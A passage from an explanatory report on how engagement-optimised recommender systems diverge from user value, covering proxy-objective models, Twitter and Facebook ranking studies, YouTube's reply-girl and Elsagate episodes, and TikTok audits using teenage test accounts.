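- the set of possible states with a total value of at least u is compact, for every choice of u, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u
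- at least one good missing from the proxy has a low enough minimum, so that it can fall far enough to do this much damage

Compactness is necessary as well as sufficient. Without it, someone could construct an incomplete proxy that the machine can maximize while total value keeps returning to some fixed level. Compactness tends to hold when each good has diminishing returns, so that each increase in revenue adds less value than the last for the resources it takes.

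In the feed example, value falls only to a limit. The model assumes that more of a good always uses more resources, and a sum of squares fits this only when no good is below zero, so total value can't drop very far. Zero is a natural minimum for some real goods, such as a feed's diversity, but not for well-being, since a feed could leave people much worse off than if they had never opened it.

The result holds for any optimisation method, but only if the objective stays fixed and optimisation continues. Companies revise their objectives, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular revision can prevent the loss. The model also applies to a platform that has already made the easy improvements. As long as a better selection of videos could still raise both revenue and well-being, the two don't have to compete.

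### A viewer with two selves

People can also watch videos they don't think are worth their time. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to a party guest who absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. The platform in the paper's model likewise aims to make its users happy but can observe only how much they watch.

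Each viewer in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the paper measures value by what the reflective self wants. After each item, the reflective self wants to continue with probability q. Items are worth v on average to it until it has had enough, and nothing after that. Watching any item also takes time that would be worth W to the viewer elsewhere.

The impulsive self reacts faster. With probability p, an item appeals to it and the viewer continues to the next item without thinking about leaving. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness", after the British word for food that makes people want another bite.

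Net value follows from counting two groups of items. The viewer watches exactly n useful items with probability qⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − q), which averages 1/(1 − q). Impulse makes no difference to this number, because the viewer wanted to continue anyway. Once the reflective self has had enough, the viewer watches exactly m more items with probability pᵐ × (1 − p), which averages p/(1 − p). Each useful item yields v − W and each wasted one costs W, so on average

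session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

These are the formulas in the paper, for a viewer who opens the app. If v is 2 and W is 1, net value is simply the number of useful items minus the number of wasted ones. With q at 0.9:

| p | Useful items | Wasted items | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
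| 0.95 | 10 | 19 | 29 | −9 |

A platform can't tell from session length alone whether a change was good for the viewer. A session of 19 items has a net value of 1 in the table, but if p were 0 and the viewer wanted to watch all 19, its net value would be 19.

The session in the bottom row shouldn't happen in the full model, where the reflective self also decides whether to open the app. Kleinberg and colleagues assume this self can estimate what a visit will be worth, so a viewer who expects to lose 9 stays away, and the session length is 0 instead of 29. Someone who underestimated the pull of the feed might still watch all 29 items and regret it.

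This is why users in the model quit abruptly. Suppose the platform gradually makes its content more moreish. Sessions grow from 10 items, reaching 20 when p is 10/11, or about 0.91. At that point the viewer wastes as many items as they enjoy, so a visit is worth nothing. If p rises any further, the viewer stops coming and engagement drops from 20 items to none. Until then, every change looked like an improvement in the platform's data. The paper links this pattern to people who announce they are deleting their accounts, who are often among the heaviest users.

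Videos can become more valuable as they become harder to stop watching. Suppose v equals 2 + p. The viewer then does best when p is about 0.68, with sessions of about 12 items and a net value of 14.7, compared with 10 for content with no pull. But a platform that maximises session length would keep raising p until it reached 0.95, where sessions last more than 29 items and net value falls to zero.

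Engagement can rise while value falls even when viewers aren't acting on impulse. Someone who wants to fit a water filter might need only one clear video worth 5, for a net value of 4. If the feed offers a drawn-out series instead, they might need ten videos worth 1.2 each, for a net value of 2, which is half as much value from ten times the engagement.

Nobody has measured p for a real feed, so the numbers here only illustrate the mechanism. In the model, if p is greater than q, then beyond some length, longer sessions are worth less to viewers than shorter ones. A platform could check for this by surveying people after sessions of different lengths.

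### What Twitter users engaged with and what they wanted

Researchers can test whether engagement and value diverge on a real platform by comparing what a feed selects with people's stated preferences, meaning what they say they want when asked. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on Twitter in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They recruited 806 adults in the United States who used the site at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts.

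A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each participant, and hid the page so that nobody saw the tweets before rating them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, saying what emotions each author was expressing, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also rated the partisan slant, any hostility toward the other side, and how the tweet changed their feelings about each side.

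The team reported the differences in standard deviations, a unit that reflects how much the ratings varied within the chronological timeline. All of the differences below were statistically significant:

| Rating | Ranked timeline compared with newest-first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
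| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

In Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline. But when the participants rated individual tweets, they only slightly preferred the ranked ones, and for political tweets they preferred those from the newest-first timeline. The researchers had expected the ranked timeline to leave people happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their rankings bring users back. Readers felt slightly happier, by 0.12, but their anger rose by 0.27, and they felt a little more sad and anxious.

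Comparing the ranked tweets with tweets from followed accounts helps rule out the explanation that people see angry tweets because they follow angry accounts. The survey helps rule out another explanation, that people prefer the angrier tweets from those accounts. If that preference were the full explanation, they should have wanted more of the political tweets that the ranking picked.

#### Ranking by what people say they want

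Milli and colleagues then built each person an alternative timeline from the roughly twenty tweets that person had rated. They gave each tweet 1 point if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, then selected the ten tweets with the most points, breaking ties at random. This timeline contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's, and more happiness.

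However, almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. The drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. Ranking by stated preference could therefore make a feed both more pleasant and more one-sided. When the team broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility toward the other side fell sharply without the added tilt toward the reader's own side.

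This test used only about twenty tweets per person, and engagement ranking had selected about half of them. A platform could draw on a much larger pool, which might include civil tweets from the other side that people would be glad to see. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. And the algorithm still influenced the newest-first timeline, since ranking affects which accounts people discover and follow, and what those accounts choose to write.

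#### Replies that run against people's values

A later audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared X's ranking with people's values instead of their opinions of single posts. The researchers collected the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024. They used a language model to identify which of 19 basic human values, such as tradition, caring or the protection of nature, each post expressed, then compared these with the users' own values.

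Available posts from followed accounts tended to match a user's values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The posts the ranking favoured from this pool tended to conflict with those values, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a repeat of the study, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

People tended to like and repost posts whose values matched their own, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was only 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats. People seem to like what they agree with and to reply partly to argue. In the score that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted for far more than a predicted like, so arguing with a post could bring in more posts of the same kind.

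Epstein and colleagues present this as a possible explanation that still needs a causal test. Their data on personal engagement came from only 149 people. A post that clashes with someone's principles can also be worth reading, so the mismatch doesn't measure lost value directly. But it suggests that "engagement" is too broad a label, and that a like may be better evidence of what a person values than a reply is.

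### Facebook's formula for meaningful interaction

In January 2018, Facebook changed its ranking with the stated aim of promoting "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), especially between friends and family, even if engagement fell somewhat. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research showing that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable.

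In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported for the Wall Street Journal that internal documents showed the company had another motive for the change. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people were posting less about their own lives, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

Facebook gave each kind of interaction a number of points:

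| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to how closely the people were connected. Narayanan reconstructs the ranking as a sum of predicted interactions, weighted by these points. Without the multipliers, a family photo that 10 percent of viewers are predicted to like scores 0.10 points per viewing. A post predicted to draw a significant comment from 1 percent of viewers scores 0.30, whether the comments are congratulations or insults.

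The change did part of what Facebook wanted. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while the decline in comments slowed. In tests that August, the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. According to one memo, users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances.

But Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting toward outrage and sensationalism, which brought in comments and reactions. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had pushed its posts from half negative to 80 percent negative. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to make bad content or fall behind. He cited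 a BuzzFeed post about things white people are guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many from people criticising the post or arguing about race.

Some of these witnesses had a motive to blame the algorithm. BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped by 13 percent in the half-year after the change, and a party that runs negative posts may want an excuse for them. But Facebook's data scientists reached a similar conclusion from their own analysis. They found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were far too common among reshared posts, and that the heavy weight on reshares was giving angry voices more reach.

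Outside data fit this account but can't confirm it. About fourteen months after the change, Nieman Lab reported that articles on abortion, religion and guns were doing well on Facebook and that the "angry" reaction dominated many pages. It added that this material might have become more popular even without help from the algorithm. A Facebook spokesman made a similar but broader argument to Hagey and Horwitz, that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

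Facebook also measured whether users were better off. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a review that grew out of a workshop with staff from seven platforms, cites several of these tests. In one, the new ranking raised the share of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5 percent. Other large tests found little or no reliable effect on satisfaction with the feed. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and users Facebook had kept off it for six months.

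By that measure, the change neither achieved its main aim nor made people measurably unhappier. These results seem to conflict with surveys from the summer of 2018, in which many users felt that their feeds had got worse, but both could be true. If publishers start writing angrier posts to suit the formula, the comparison group sees those posts too, so comparing the two groups will miss much of the harm.

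#### Attempts to repair the formula

Facebook's staff proposed several repairs, including weakening a part of the formula that promoted a post if people further down a chain of reshares seemed likely to share or comment on it. Early tests showed that doing this for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. When staff proposed extending it to other posts, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if it materially reduced MSI, the metric Facebook had introduced as a proxy for value, according to an internal memo.

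In 2020, the company also cut the weight of a reshare from 30 times that of a like to 1.5 times. Comments kept a high weight, and Narayanan thinks it quite possible that this change also backfired, because divisive posts reliably attract comments. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts.

### When engagement does track value

Despite these problems, engagement is often a reasonable guide to what people want. A platform usually knows little about a person beyond their past behavior, and it has to rank posts somehow. Instagram reported that before it introduced ranking in 2016, people were missing 70 percent of the posts in their feeds. Narayanan, who criticizes engagement ranking, also credits recommendations with finding material for small audiences. His example is videos about restaurants in Princeton, New Jersey, a town too small to support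 its own food account.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in the two-selves model, maximising engagement comes close to maximising value if no content is very moreish and all content is about equally valuable. For example, if p, which measures how moreish an item is, never exceeds 0.1 and every item is worth 2, the viewer loses at most about 0.22 in value compared with the best possible feed. They call such content "salad", as opposed to potato chips. Someone who watches twenty pottery lessons, for instance, probably gets value from them.

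Cunningham and colleagues found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement increases both time spent and retention, compared with chronological order. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram over three months. On Twitter, people who had a chronological feed for years saw about 38 percent fewer tweets a day. The ranked feeds in these comparisons also used signals other than engagement, so predicted engagement may not explain the whole difference.

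#### What happens in the long run

Content that people regret can raise session length more easily than retention. In the two-selves model, the impulsive self can prolong a session, but the reflective self decides whether to start one. Return visits are therefore a better sign of value than session length, though less so if people open an app out of habit.

Companies say they pay attention to this. According to *Ranking by engagement* (2023), platform leaders care most about long-run retention and would give up substantial engagement to get more daily users. In a Lawfare article, people who have long worked at and studied large platforms also reject the idea that companies simply maximise engagement. They argue that a company that wants its platform to last has to consider whether people enjoy it.

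Several company experiments support them. The figures come from Cunningham and colleagues, except for the one on notifications, which Narayanan reports:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube added watch time to an objective that had counted only clicks | Clicks fell | Retention rose |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time was up after three months |
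| Facebook removed some measures of quality from a group's ranking | Impressions were up about 0.4% after a month | Activity was down after two years |
| Facebook showed more notifications | Engagement rose | Engagement fell over a year |

In each case, people eventually used the platform more under the option that had looked worse at first. Cunningham and colleagues note that platforms usually decide whether to launch a change after a test of one or two weeks. A test that short, judged on engagement alone, would probably have favoured the wrong option every time. Poor content does reduce use in the long run, but a company may have made hundreds of other changes by the time the effect appears.

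Narayanan explains which kinds of regret these tests can detect. If people enjoy a feed for two hours and feel bad afterwards, fewer of them will open the app over the next few days, and an ordinary experiment will show it. If they decide after six months that the app has done nothing for them, the company will see them leave but won't know which change was responsible. And if a feed harms people other than the viewer, even an experiment lasting years might find nothing. Someone who enjoys election misinformation has no reason to quit over its effect on the election, and any damage affects people in both groups of the experiment.

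Going back to newest-first order doesn't reliably solve this. In the 2020 experiments, people with mostly chronological feeds saw 70 percent more material from untrustworthy sources on Facebook and 20 percent more on Instagram. But Cunningham and colleagues note that the ranked feeds included measures of quality, which may account for the difference. Many of the workshop's participants said that, on their own platforms, content with higher predicted engagement tended to be lower in quality, particularly political and health content.

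Northwestern University (2026) reported on an experiment with a feed that gave less space to toxic posts and extremely frequent posters, and more to constructive discussion. People saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much as before.

Facebook asked users which posts were good or bad for the world and found that the posts that reached the most people were more likely to be rated bad. It trained a model to recognise such posts and rank them lower. Narayanan reports that the first version worked, but people opened the app less often, and Facebook replaced it with a weaker one. Measuring retention did not count against these posts, because people kept coming back for things that other users thought were bad for the world.

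## YouTube videos made to fit the ranking formula

Publishers that turned to outrage on Facebook already had businesses, but some people on YouTube built whole channels around what the ranking would promote. Journalists closely documented two cases: the "reply girls" of 2011 and 2012, and the disturbing children's videos that became notorious in 2017 as "Elsagate".

### The reply girls

In 2011, YouTube users could post a video as a response to someone else's. According to a June 2012 profile in LA Weekly, YouTube put these responses "almost automatically" at the top of the suggestions beside the original. Anyone who responded to a popular video on the YouTube homepage could expect thousands of views from people who had come to watch the original.

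Alejandra Gaitan, a Canadian who said she had lived below the poverty line for seven years, opened a channel called thereplygirl that July. Others soon copied her. *YouTube or boob tube?*, a Daily Dot article by Eördögh, describes their method. A reply girl found a video that was starting to spread, copied all its tags (the keywords that describe a video to the system) and filmed herself talking about it in a low-cut top. The tags placed her video among the related videos, where its thumbnail attracted clicks. Her commentary often made little sense, and sometimes she clearly hadn't watched the original. Each reply girl made 5 to 15 of these videos a day.

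Yogscast, a team of video-game commentators, complained that the responses were crowding out the next episodes of its series. In January 2012 it replaced one video's tags with an insult to the people copying them, and the reply girls copied the insult too.

Megan Lee Heart, who ran a channel called MeganSpeaks, used each video to learn how to get more views on the next. Her first video response showed only her face and asked viewers whether anyone had ever proposed to them. She then realised that YouTube favored responses, and saw from other women's videos that cleavage drew clicks. She also added a neon arrow or a word such as "FAIL" in capitals. LA Weekly notes that YouTube's own handbook for creators recommended much the same techniques, including careful choice of tags and thumbnails.

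By June 2012 her channel had 47 million views. She put her income at about $2,000 per million views, which would come to $94,000. At that rate, an uploader could profit even if most videos failed. If ten responses cost $20 each to make and nine earn nothing, a tenth with 200,000 views would still bring in $400, twice the cost of all ten. The uploader therefore has a reason to keep making more without knowing which will succeed.

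Many viewers pressed "dislike" on the videos, but the videos still spread. Many of Heart's views came from detractors who kept returning to complain, and she said she received constant death threats. Eördögh also relayed the website Gawker's claim that a dislike helped a video's ranking because YouTube counted it as a form of comment.

### From clicks to minutes watched

In March 2012, YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* announced that time watched would become the main measure for suggesting videos, although clicks would still count. The company compared its old method to recommending a television show because many people had briefly flipped to the channel. Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views* reports that YouTube extended the change to search later that year.

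Invented numbers show how this changed the incentive. Suppose YouTube shows a reply girl's video and a real match highlight 1,000 times each:

| | Reply video | Match highlight |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 100 | 30 |
| Average time watched | 10 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Total time watched | 17 minutes | 120 minutes |

The reply video wins on clicks by more than three to one and loses on minutes by seven to one.

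Two weeks after the change, Gaitan told Eördögh in *YouTube's traffic still affected by the Reply Girls* that her responses still appeared beside popular videos, but for one to five hours instead of one or two days. YouTube didn't explain this, but it may have placed new videos by their tags until it had enough viewing data. Gaitan's views fell from hundreds of thousands to around a thousand at best. Heart closed her account within a few months.

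The change also affected people who had never made a response. Kaleb Nation, another YouTuber, lost at least 15 percent of his traffic, while the musician Joe Penna gained 15 percent. Daily views across YouTube dropped by about 20 percent in a single day, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015).

Sources disagree about the effect on total viewing. YouTube said in August 2012 that watch time had risen immediately. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that views and total time on the site had both fallen, although the average time per video had risen from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95.

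The reply girls may not have been the main reason for the change. Eördögh presents it as YouTube's answer to them, but Cristos Goodrow, the engineering director in charge of recommendations, gave Business Insider a broader explanation. In 2011, his team had used machine learning to maximise clicks, and views soared. The engineers then noticed that people were hopping from one disappointing video to the next. Someone looking for footage of a recent fight might click on a picture of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. The system counted each of these clicks as a success. YouTube also had a commercial reason for the change, because it was trying to compete with Hulu and Netflix on quality, according to LA Weekly. *Cleavage Control* (Bucher, 2018) uses the episode to examine how changes to an algorithm determine what counts as valuable on a platform.

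Ranking by watch time penalises a misleading video only if viewers leave once they see what it is, so it is a weak protection for two-year-olds, who may keep watching.

### Elsa, Spider-Man and the youngest viewers

Mark Bergen, a journalist who wrote a history of YouTube, told Ackermann in *How Much Do Parents Really Know About YouTube?* that children's videos began to boom on the site in about 2012. YouTube also began paying creators more widely that year, so the boom can't be attributed to the watch-time formula alone. Bergen gives the example of the nursery rhyme "Finger Family". An animated version did well, the algorithm promoted it, and other channels made their own, some with actors in costume. YouTube staff used the word "replica" for channels that imitated one another in this way.

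Elsagate takes its name from Elsa, the heroine of Disney's *Frozen*. The videos put her, Spider-Man, Peppa Pig and other familiar characters into scenes with injections, violence, pregnancy or sexual hints. In one, a dentist painfully pulls out Peppa's teeth. Uploaders filled the titles with characters' names and phrases such as "learn colors" and "nursery rhymes". Many videos had music but no speech, so children in any country could watch them. Bergen thinks Disney also left a gap in supply by keeping its most valuable characters off YouTube.

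A toddler can't read a title and may not know how to leave a video. GBH (2017), a public broadcaster in Boston, described the videos auto-playing in endless succession on phones and tablets. Watch time accumulates whether or not the child likes what is playing, as it does when a viewer falls asleep during the water videos.

In the best-known case, Staci Burns, a mother in Indiana, was cooking when her three-year-old son screamed that a monster was scaring him. He was watching an imitation *PAW Patrol* cartoon in which the characters die after a doll from a horror film hypnotises them. International Business Times' *Youtube Kids app shows three-year-old boy fake PAW Patrol cartoon suicide video* retells the story from a New York Times report of November 2017. The boy was using YouTube Kids, an app for young children that YouTube had launched in 2015 and that had about 11 million weekly users.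 According to Bergen, the company had considered choosing the app's videos by hand but decided against it, partly because small children love footage of trains and airplanes, which nobody would have classed as children's video.

### Bridle's analysis and the evidence for it

Two days after the New York Times report, the writer and artist James Bridle published an essay on Medium called "Something is wrong on the internet". Bridle argued that parodies, knockoffs and channels catering to the algorithm all drew on one another until it was hard to tell what a person had made and what a machine had assembled, and that the problem therefore went beyond a few malicious uploaders. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* quotes a passage in which Bridle wrote of "a kind of violence inherent in the combination of digital systems and capitalist incentives".

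In the TED talk *The nightmare videos of children's YouTube*, Bridle (2018) began with a harmless video of a man opening chocolate eggs to reveal the toys inside. The video had 30 million views, and its channel had 8 billion. A search for "surprise eggs" showed a count of 10 million videos, which combined brands and materials in ever stranger ways.

Anyone could check the videos, their many near-copies and their high view counts, but it was much harder to establish who made them and how. The producers whom reporters traced employed people, although Bridle's talk refers to algorithmically created mashups. The New York Times linked one channel, Super Zeus TV, to a website registered in Ho Chi Minh City, where a man said a team of about 100 people worked on the videos. Reporters traced another group of near-identical channels to live actors near Quebec City. These cases show that people can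 produce repetitive, keyword-driven videos in bulk without automation, but they don't rule out automation elsewhere. No evidence emerged to support some observers' suspicion that bots had inflated the view counts.

The producers' motives were uncertain too. Burns thought they enjoyed tormenting children, whereas Bridle's talk stressed advertising revenue. That revenue would explain the number of videos, but not why the scenes were so often frightening.

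View counts also couldn't show how often recommendations led a child from an ordinary cartoon to a disturbing one. Dailymotion's *On YouTube Kids, Startling Videos Slip Past Filters* reproduces a passage in which Malik Ducard, YouTube's head of family content, called the inappropriate videos "the extreme needle in the haystack". At the time, outsiders had no measurements to test his claim.

### Toy Freaks and YouTube's response

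Bridle's essay also discussed Toy Freaks, a channel run by Greg Chism, a single father in the American Midwest. The channel showed his two young daughters in gross-out scenes, often frightened or crying, and was among the hundred most-viewed on YouTube. YouTube closed it in November 2017, when it had about 8.5 million subscribers. Police looked into the videos, and Chism did not face criminal charges.

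Chism later told the journalist Jon Ronson, for a book published in 2026, that YouTube had encouraged the channel's content and titles, enrolled him in an online course and given him a personal adviser. He has an obvious reason to share the blame, but his account fits Heart's experience five years earlier, when she used techniques from YouTube's handbook.

On 22 November 2017, YouTube vice president Wright acknowledged in *5 ways we're toughening our approach to protect families on YouTube* a growing trend of videos that tried to pass as family-friendly and clearly were not. YouTube said it had closed 50 channels in a week and deleted thousands of videos, which together had billions of views, according to Tubefilter (2017). Five days later it told BuzzFeed News that it had closed more than 270 accounts, removed over 150,000 videos and withdrawn advertising from nearly 2 million videos. These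 later figures come from a wider clean-up that also dealt with predatory comments on videos of children, so they don't measure the size of Elsagate.

YouTube had already tried to reduce the profits. In June 2017 it barred advertising on videos that misused family characters, but the ban didn't remove the videos or stop the system from recommending them. In December, YouTube said it was training machine-learning software to find videos that endangered children and would regularly publish figures on removals. After a later federal privacy case, uploaders also had to declare whether each video was made for children. Videos declared as made for children can't have comments or certain kinds of advertising.

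Unlike the 2012 change to what the ranking rewarded, YouTube's 2017 changes mainly affected which videos could stay online and earn money. Uploaders could still try the same approach with other characters. In 2021, Wired found dozens of grotesque animations aimed at fans of the games *Minecraft* and *Among Us*. It stopped short of calling them a repeat of Elsagate, because the videos weren't on YouTube Kids and much of the shocking material was only in the thumbnails.

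### How often recommendations led to unsuitable videos

In *Disturbed YouTube for Kids* (2019), Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues tried to measure the risk by simulating a toddler's browsing. The team and a group of students labelled 4,797 videos by hand and used them to train a classifier that could tell inappropriate videos from appropriate ones with 84.3 percent accuracy. A program then searched YouTube for a children's keyword, picked one of the top ten results at random and followed ten random recommendations in a row. It did this 100 times for each keyword.

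When the keywords came from Elsagate titles with the offensive words removed, 3.5 percent of these walks included at least one inappropriate video. For other children's keywords, such as the names of classic cartoons, the figure was 1.3 percent.

The paper says that children are "likely" to encounter disturbing videos. At these rates, that is not true of a single session, but it could be true over many. If a child took one such walk a day and each carried the same independent risk, the chance of encountering at least one inappropriate video in 30 days would be 66 percent at the higher rate and 32 percent at the lower. Inappropriate videos could therefore be rare, as Ducard said, and still reach a large share of regular viewers.

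The results give little support to the idea of a rabbit hole, a run of recommendations that keeps returning to one kind of content or leads to more extreme versions of it. Most of the inappropriate videos appeared at the first step, and fewer appeared as the walks went on. Papadamou and colleagues also mapped the recommendations between videos. In the Elsagate-related part of the map, 3.3 percent of the recommendations beside inappropriate videos led to other inappropriate videos, about five times the 0.6 percent rate beside appropriate videos. Nearly 97 percent of the recommendations beside inappropriate videos still led to appropriate ones.

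The true risk may have been far higher than 3.5 percent, because the classifier missed some disturbing videos. The team checked all 338 videos that the classifier had flagged during the walks and found that 84.6 percent, or about 286, were disturbing. They also checked 300 of the 176,619 it had passed as appropriate, and 1.6 percent of those were disturbing. If that share held for the rest, the classifier missed about 2,800 disturbing videos, roughly ten times as many as it caught. This estimate is very rough because it depends on only about five videos in the sample.

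The simulation also clicked at random, while a real child chooses favorite characters and builds up a history that influences later recommendations. The real risk could therefore be higher or lower. The team couldn't test YouTube Kids because YouTube offered no way to collect its data.

Among the Elsagate-related videos that people had labelled, suitable ones had substantially more views than disturbing ones, so the characters probably drew viewers more than the disturbing scenes did. Because both kinds of video used the same popular tags, the keywords that led viewers to harmless cartoons could also lead them to disturbing videos. The disturbing videos had a higher proportion of likes, which the researchers took as a sign of manipulation but did not confirm.

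By May 2019, 20.5 percent of the disturbing videos in the labelled set had gone offline, compared with 9.65 percent of the suitable ones. Uploaders may have deleted some of these themselves. The disturbing videos were 942 days old on average, so YouTube had had plenty of time to find them.

### What young children watch

Michigan Medicine's *Young Kids' YouTube Viewing Dominated by Consumerism, Ads* reports on a study of what children actually watched, which found that only about 4 percent of the videos had high educational value. Toy unboxings were among the most popular, and videos of people playing games such as *Minecraft* were very common. Some gaming videos contained rude language or carried ads unsuitable for children. Such viewing is much more common than anything resembling Elsagate, and raises the milder question of whether hours of unboxing are worth a child's time.

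In July 2026, the researcher Jenny Radesky told Brookings (2026), a research institute in Washington, that AI-generated videos aimed at children had begun to appear a year or two earlier, and that many were eye-catching but meaningless. Parents send her laboratory links to the YouTube videos their toddlers have watched, and the researchers watch the videos and rate their quality. Unlike the 2019 simulation, this method uses real children's viewing, but the links don't show whether a child reached a video through a recommendation, a search or a parent's choice.

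## TikTok feeds that repeat videos about sadness, self-harm and body image

People can watch TikTok's main feed, "For You", for hours without searching for anything or following anyone. The recommender picks every video on this feed, so researchers know how each one reached the viewer. Since 2023, several groups have registered new accounts with teenage ages and recorded how quickly distressing or hateful videos appeared.

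### Why a full-screen feed learns quickly

When someone clicks on one video from a page of twenty thumbnails, the click doesn't show whether they found the other nineteen dull or never noticed them. A full-screen feed shows one video at a time, so the viewer has to watch it or swipe it away. Either way, the app can record how long it stayed on screen.

TikTok can collect hundreds of these measurements in one sitting, even from someone who never likes, comments or follows. In one test in Amnesty International's *Driven into the Darkness* (2023), a new account reached its twentieth video in less than three minutes, a pace of more than 400 videos an hour.

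People linger on videos for different reasons. Suppose two viewers each spend 18 seconds on a ten-second clip of a girl crying. One is comforted to see somebody who feels the same way, while the other is upset and watches again to find out what is wrong. The log records 1.8 plays for both, so both are likely to get more clips like it.

A 21-year-old student in Manila with bipolar disorder, whom Amnesty International calls Luis, said that a video that caught his attention led to more like it "even if you don't like it". He estimated that when he felt low, about 80 percent of his feed related to mental health. The sad videos kept coming even when he was happy, because the feed was still responding to what he had watched in a worse mood.

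Ruofan Ding, who worked on TikTok's recommendation engine from 2020 to 2024, told the BBC that his team paid little attention to what posts contained. "To us, all the content is just an ID," he said in the report, which MyJoyOnline republished. A recommender can fill a feed with sad videos even if nothing in the system represents sadness, as long as people who linger on one sad video tend to linger on others.

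### Tests with new teenage accounts

Amnesty International, the human rights organisation, repeated its 2023 work in France for *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025). The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, used similar methods in *Amplifying Antisemitism* (2026) to look for antisemitic videos.

| Test | Accounts | Behavior | Time until harmful content | Share of the feed |
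|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesty International, 2023, automated | 40, of which 31 were analysed; aged 13; US and Kenya | Some groups rewatched videos with mental-health terms in the description | 4 to 5 hours until it dominated the feed | In a sample, 17% potentially harmful in the first hour and 44% in the tenth |
| Amnesty International, 2023, manual | 3; aged 13; US, Kenya and the Philippines | A researcher rewatched videos about sadness or mental health | About 3 minutes or less until the first relevant video | 57% to 72% about mental health, starting 3 to 20 minutes in |
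| Amnesty International, 2025, manual | 3; aged 13; France | As above | 5 minutes for sadness; 45 minutes for suicidal thoughts on two accounts, under 3 hours on all | Up to half sad or depressive after 15 to 20 minutes |
| Amnesty International, 2025, automated | 12; aged 13; France | Copied parts of one manual account's viewing, or watched only harmless videos | Not measured | Up to 21.4% sad, depressive or about self-harm |
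| *Amplifying Antisemitism*, 2026 | 10; aged 15; UK | Searched for topics and watched related videos, then a bot continued | 1 to 1.5 hours for antisemitic or extremist videos | Antisemitic share not given |

#### Kenya, the Philippines and the United States in 2023

The automated accounts each ran for just under an hour a day for ten days. They never searched, liked, commented or followed anyone, so rewatching was the only deliberate signal they sent. One group rewatched videos whose descriptions contained any of 150 mental-health terms. A control group did the same for 480 general terms on subjects such as animals, comedy and travel.

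Amnesty International concluded that after five or six hours, almost half the videos shown to accounts interested in mental health were both on that subject and potentially harmful. Its detailed figures suggest a slightly lower share. At the peak, 40 to 55 percent of the videos on the US accounts carried a mental-health term. Reviewers checked a sample of 540 videos by hand and found that 62 percent of those with such a term were potentially harmful, as were 18 percent of those without one. If these rates also held at the peak, 36 to 42 percent of the videos were potentially harmful.

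Reviewers placed 147 of the sampled videos in the broad category "potentially harmful". In 68 of them, people talked about their own anxiety, depression or self-harm without romanticising it. Another 15 glamorised or trivialised these things, and five mentioned plans for self-harm or suicide, or explained or encouraged either. Amnesty was concerned about feeds repeating such videos for hours, including those that might be harmless or helpful on their own.

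The feeds of accounts that rewatched both mental-health and general videos did not fill with mental-health videos, which made up at most 1.4 percent of what they were shown. The researchers attributed this to the larger number of general terms and the greater supply of videos that matched them. A teenager who watches some sad videos among many about football and cooking may therefore never see a feed like those in the headline results.

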